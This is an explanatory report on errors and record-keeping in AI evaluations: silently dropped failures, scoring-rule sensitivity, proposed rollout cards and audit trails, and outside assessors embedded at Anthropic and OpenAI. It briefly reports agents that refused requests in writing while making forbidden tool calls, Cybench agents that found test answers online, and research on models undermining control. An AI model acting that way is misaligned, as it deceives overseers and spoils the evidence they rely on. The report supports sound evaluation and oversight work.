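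The severity varied. In 11 cases, the code silently turned failures into part of the score. In 31, it dropped them without a visible count, and in nine it logged them somewhere but left them out of the headline result. One repository is counted twice because two of its tests behave differently. FastChat, the software behind two well-known chatbot rankings, stores −1 when it can't read its judge's rating, then deletes every −1 before averaging. A model whose answers often get unreadable ratings therefore has those answers left out of its average, and the published number doesn't show that any are missing.

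Inspect, UK AISI's testing software, did better than most because it reports each error by default. But users often turn that setting off, and Inspect then gives no count of errors by type. This finding is the most relevant to safety because many safety tests run on Inspect.

Masters and colleagues chose the repositories to cover several categories of software, not at random, and included only those that calculate a publishable score themselves. Finding none that reported failures properly is still striking, because if even 6% of similar repositories did, a random sample of 50 would include at least one about 95% of the time.

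The team also kept stored results fixed and changed only the rule that turned them into a score.

| Benchmark | Change of rule | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | Different programs for running and reading answers | 0.6 points |
| GPQA (science questions) | Different programs for reading answers | 1.0 point |
| BrowseComp (web search) | Four different graders | Up to 4.2 points |
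| SWE-bench Verified | Missing patches count as failures, or drop out | Gap between two agents shrinks from 15.6 to 13.3 points |
| τ-bench | Check the final database, or compare the agent's actions with a list | 16.9 points, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet swap places |
| MLE-bench (machine learning contests) | Beat the median entrant, or win a gold medal | 34.2% falls to 13.3% |

The effects are much larger for agents than for short answers, because an agent's run leaves the scorer more to decide. The SWE-bench gap shrinks because one agent submitted no patch for 50 of the 500 tasks and the other for only four, so leaving those tasks out helps the first agent more. Each rule is defensible, and winning gold is naturally harder than beating the median. These changes lead to a bookkeeping error only when someone puts scores from two rules in one column as if they were comparable. Without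 a record of the rule, a reader can't tell that this has happened.

Researchers can also use stored runs to study questions that the original score did not cover. Masters and colleagues took the released data from GAP, a safety benchmark for agents with tools, and selected the 4,855 responses whose text was safe. In 1,002 of them (21%), the agent had made a forbidden tool call, and in nearly all of these it had also refused the request in writing. The finding was probably not a complete surprise, since according to the original GAP paper's subtitle, safe text does not guarantee safe tool calls. The analysis required no new runs because the released file contained labels for both the text and the tool calls.

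### What a usable record contains

Masters and colleagues propose publishing a "rollout card" with each set of results. It holds the full record of every attempt, including failures, and a list of the scoring rules with their versions. It also holds a "drops manifest", which lists what each score used and left out. If privacy or licensing prevents full release, the card records whether the public copy is redacted, restricted or only a summary. Kirgis and colleagues also want logs to include the scorer's input, its written criteria and its decision.

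Together with the faults that auditors have found, these proposals suggest a minimum record for a safety score.

| What to record | Detail needed | A case where it would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Items and answer key | Exact version of each file | EVMbench's list of vulnerabilities shrank from 120 to 117 without explanation |
| Scorer | Code version and, for a judge, the model, instructions and cut-off | τ²-bench changed the pass criteria for 14 airline tasks |
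| Model and settings | Model version, provider, date, scaffold, effort level and token limit | Together AI served a newer DeepSeek R1 under the old name |
| Raw outputs | Every response, tool call and error message, with its origin | HAL's logs listed the scorer's actions as the agent's |
| Exclusions | Number of failed, skipped and unscored attempts, with reasons | HAL scored only 51% of one scaffold's episodes |
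| Changes | Date, old and new values, reason, and the person or program responsible | OpenAI changed its GPT-6 Astra figures twice in two days |

Recording an exact version is called pinning. Programmers usually do it with a hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents that changes if any character does. Masters and colleagues pinned each of the 50 repositories, so readers can open the exact lines the team criticises. Pinning works less well for a judge on a provider's servers, because the provider can replace the model and keep the name. The stored verdicts may then be the only lasting evidence of how the judge behaved.

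When an answer key or scorer changes, a before-and-after table should list every verdict that changed. A new average alone can hide changes that cancel out, as they nearly did on ImageNet-Hard. METR (2026) did something similar for its review of an Anthropic risk report, publishing the original and updated versions side by side with an appendix on the differences.

People who have already downloaded a dataset may never see an erratum posted on a website. If the erratum is a machine-readable file inside the dataset, as Liu proposed for HAL, a program can apply the corrections whenever someone loads the data. Kirgis and colleagues also recommend a public register of known faults for each benchmark, because reports of these faults are spread across papers, blog posts and social media.

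### "Verified" scores and audit trails

Hugging Face has a way to record where a score came from, but hardly anyone seems to use it. Its official leaderboards collect scores from small files that model makers or other users add to a model's page. Each row has a "verified" field that turns on only if the row includes a cryptographic token proving that the test ran on Hugging Face's own computing service using Inspect.

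*Leaderboards de IA en Hugging Face* (Blanco, 2026) reports a count by the AI developer VIDRAFT, which checked 1,108 rows on 44 leaderboards on 22 October 2026 and found no verified scores. VIDRAFT has an interest in these rankings because its own model led 11 of the 44, but its rows were also unverified. The count shows that verification is not yet a working safeguard on these leaderboards, though not that any of the scores are wrong.

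Model makers can also describe their method in a notes field, but it is blank in 16 of the 44 top-ranked rows. The method can affect which model ranks first. VIDRAFT's model scored 100% on a mathematics contest when only the most common of its 16 answers counted, and 98.75% when every answer counted. That difference of 1.25 points is larger than the model's lead on MMLU-Pro, which was 0.12 points.

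A verified score would still depend on the benchmark's answer key. Even if Hugging Face verified every MMLU-Pro result, the key would contain the same mistakes. To address flaws in the benchmarks themselves, Ganhotra proposes the norm "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would report how people reviewed the benchmark, what they removed, which hidden requirements the tests assume and how the makers tried to prevent leaks. The leaderboard would also give a second score for any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest.

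Ganhotra wants the same rule for companies' private tests. OpenAI, for instance, reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on an internal programming test, up from 68.5% for the previous model, without describing the tasks or how it had checked them. Ganhotra's proposal concerns coding benchmarks and covers the test more than individual runs. Readers of such an audit trail would have learned about broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro but not about HAL's unscored episodes, so a leaderboard needs a record of its runs as well as an audit of its items.

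### Safety tests that outsiders cannot see

None of the four levels is open to the public when a developer keeps the items, outputs and scoring code secret. The remaining option is to give a few outsiders access, which two leading developers began to do in late 2026.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would get "employee-like access" and publish its own risk assessments. Anthropic argues that it can't publish all its safety information because some would help attackers or competitors. According to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), the six METR staff can use internal tools almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and the company can't veto what they publish. However, it can require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic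 Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

This is a large change from METR's earlier terms. Five days after the announcement, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they had agreed to write under those terms. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to block publication, though it made no redactions. Reviewers who see only a report can test its argument, but they can't discover that a script miscounted the results behind it.

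OpenAI followed in November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The most detailed public terms are in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff can examine selected alignment tests, many stored transcripts and the models' unedited reasoning. They can also use some of their own tools and tests on a handful of models.

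The Transluce terms don't mention re-scoring, but they provide most of what it requires. With the transcripts and its own judge, Transluce could re-score old runs and compare the results with OpenAI's. It might also be able to re-label items, depending on how much of each test "review" includes. METR's access at Anthropic is probably broad enough for re-scoring too, if it is close to what the company's own risk assessors have.

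Transluce's main limitation is that OpenAI chooses which tests it sees. The faults it finds therefore can't be used to estimate the error rate in the other tests, and audits of flagged items have the same problem. Transluce can ask to see more tests, and it plans to report which requests OpenAI refused. It also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If it found a scoring error in those results, the finding would go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and would not be made public.

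Apollo Research has more time, with six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes access within agreed limits and a right to explain those limits publicly. That right matters for error checking because a report of no mistakes means little unless readers know what the assessors could examine.

Critics think OpenAI has offered less than it promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said he would grant. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, makes the same complaint but welcomes the choice of assessors and the fact that OpenAI acted voluntarily. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

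More access will not necessarily produce more checks for clerical mistakes. Transluce wants to know how well OpenAI's tests detect deception and manipulation, and Apollo is investigating whether models try to undermine attempts to control them. These are bigger questions than whether a script calculated an average correctly, and a small team with six weeks may reasonably decide not to check the arithmetic. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has argued that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Repeatable tests are more useful than expertise for finding bookkeeping errors, because assessors can redo a calculation instead of trusting it.

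### Openness and its costs

Keeping records is much cheaper than recreating them. Masters and colleagues cite estimates that the cost of testing leading models has risen 3- to 18-fold a year, so a run that nobody stored may be too expensive to repeat. People's time is the larger expense. Abbas and colleagues have to repeat their manual tests whenever someone updates a benchmark's code. They suggest a shared database of trusted logs so that organisations don't each pay to reproduce the same result.

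Publishing those records is harder to justify for safety tests. A transcript in which a model explains how to make a weapon is dangerous to release, and logs from real users may contain private information. Public test items can also end up in training data or in an agent's search results. This can quickly spoil a test, as happened when Cybench agents found their answers online.

Partial release avoids some of these problems. HAL encrypts its logs but publishes the program that decrypts them, which should keep the text out of most automatically collected training data while letting any researcher read it. For hazardous tests, a developer could publish each item's number and score without the text. Outsiders could then recalculate the averages, count the missing runs and look for suspicious response patterns, though they couldn't check the labels. A developer could also publish a hash of the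 secret test file on the day of the test, so that an assessor who later gained access could confirm that nobody had changed the items since.

Someone trusted has to examine in private any labels and outputs that are too dangerous to release. Kirgis and colleagues recommend restricted access for independent evaluators. Abbas and colleagues want a common procedure for private test sets, which researchers now protect in many different ways.

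### Evidence that these practices work

Nobody appears to have measured whether better records reduce errors. Masters and colleagues tested rollout cards only on results that already existed. They showed that stored runs make some problems visible, but did not show that teams who publish cards make fewer mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues found many faults by reading logs, but they had no comparison group. Nobody uses Hugging Face's "verified" field, so it can't provide evidence, and the pilots at OpenAI are too new to have produced results.

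Simply comparing how many errors have been found in open and closed benchmarks would be misleading, because outsiders can find most errors only when the records are published. A fairer test would be to plant mistakes in copies of stored results, give some reviewers the full record and others only the scores and released code, and count how many mistakes each group finds.
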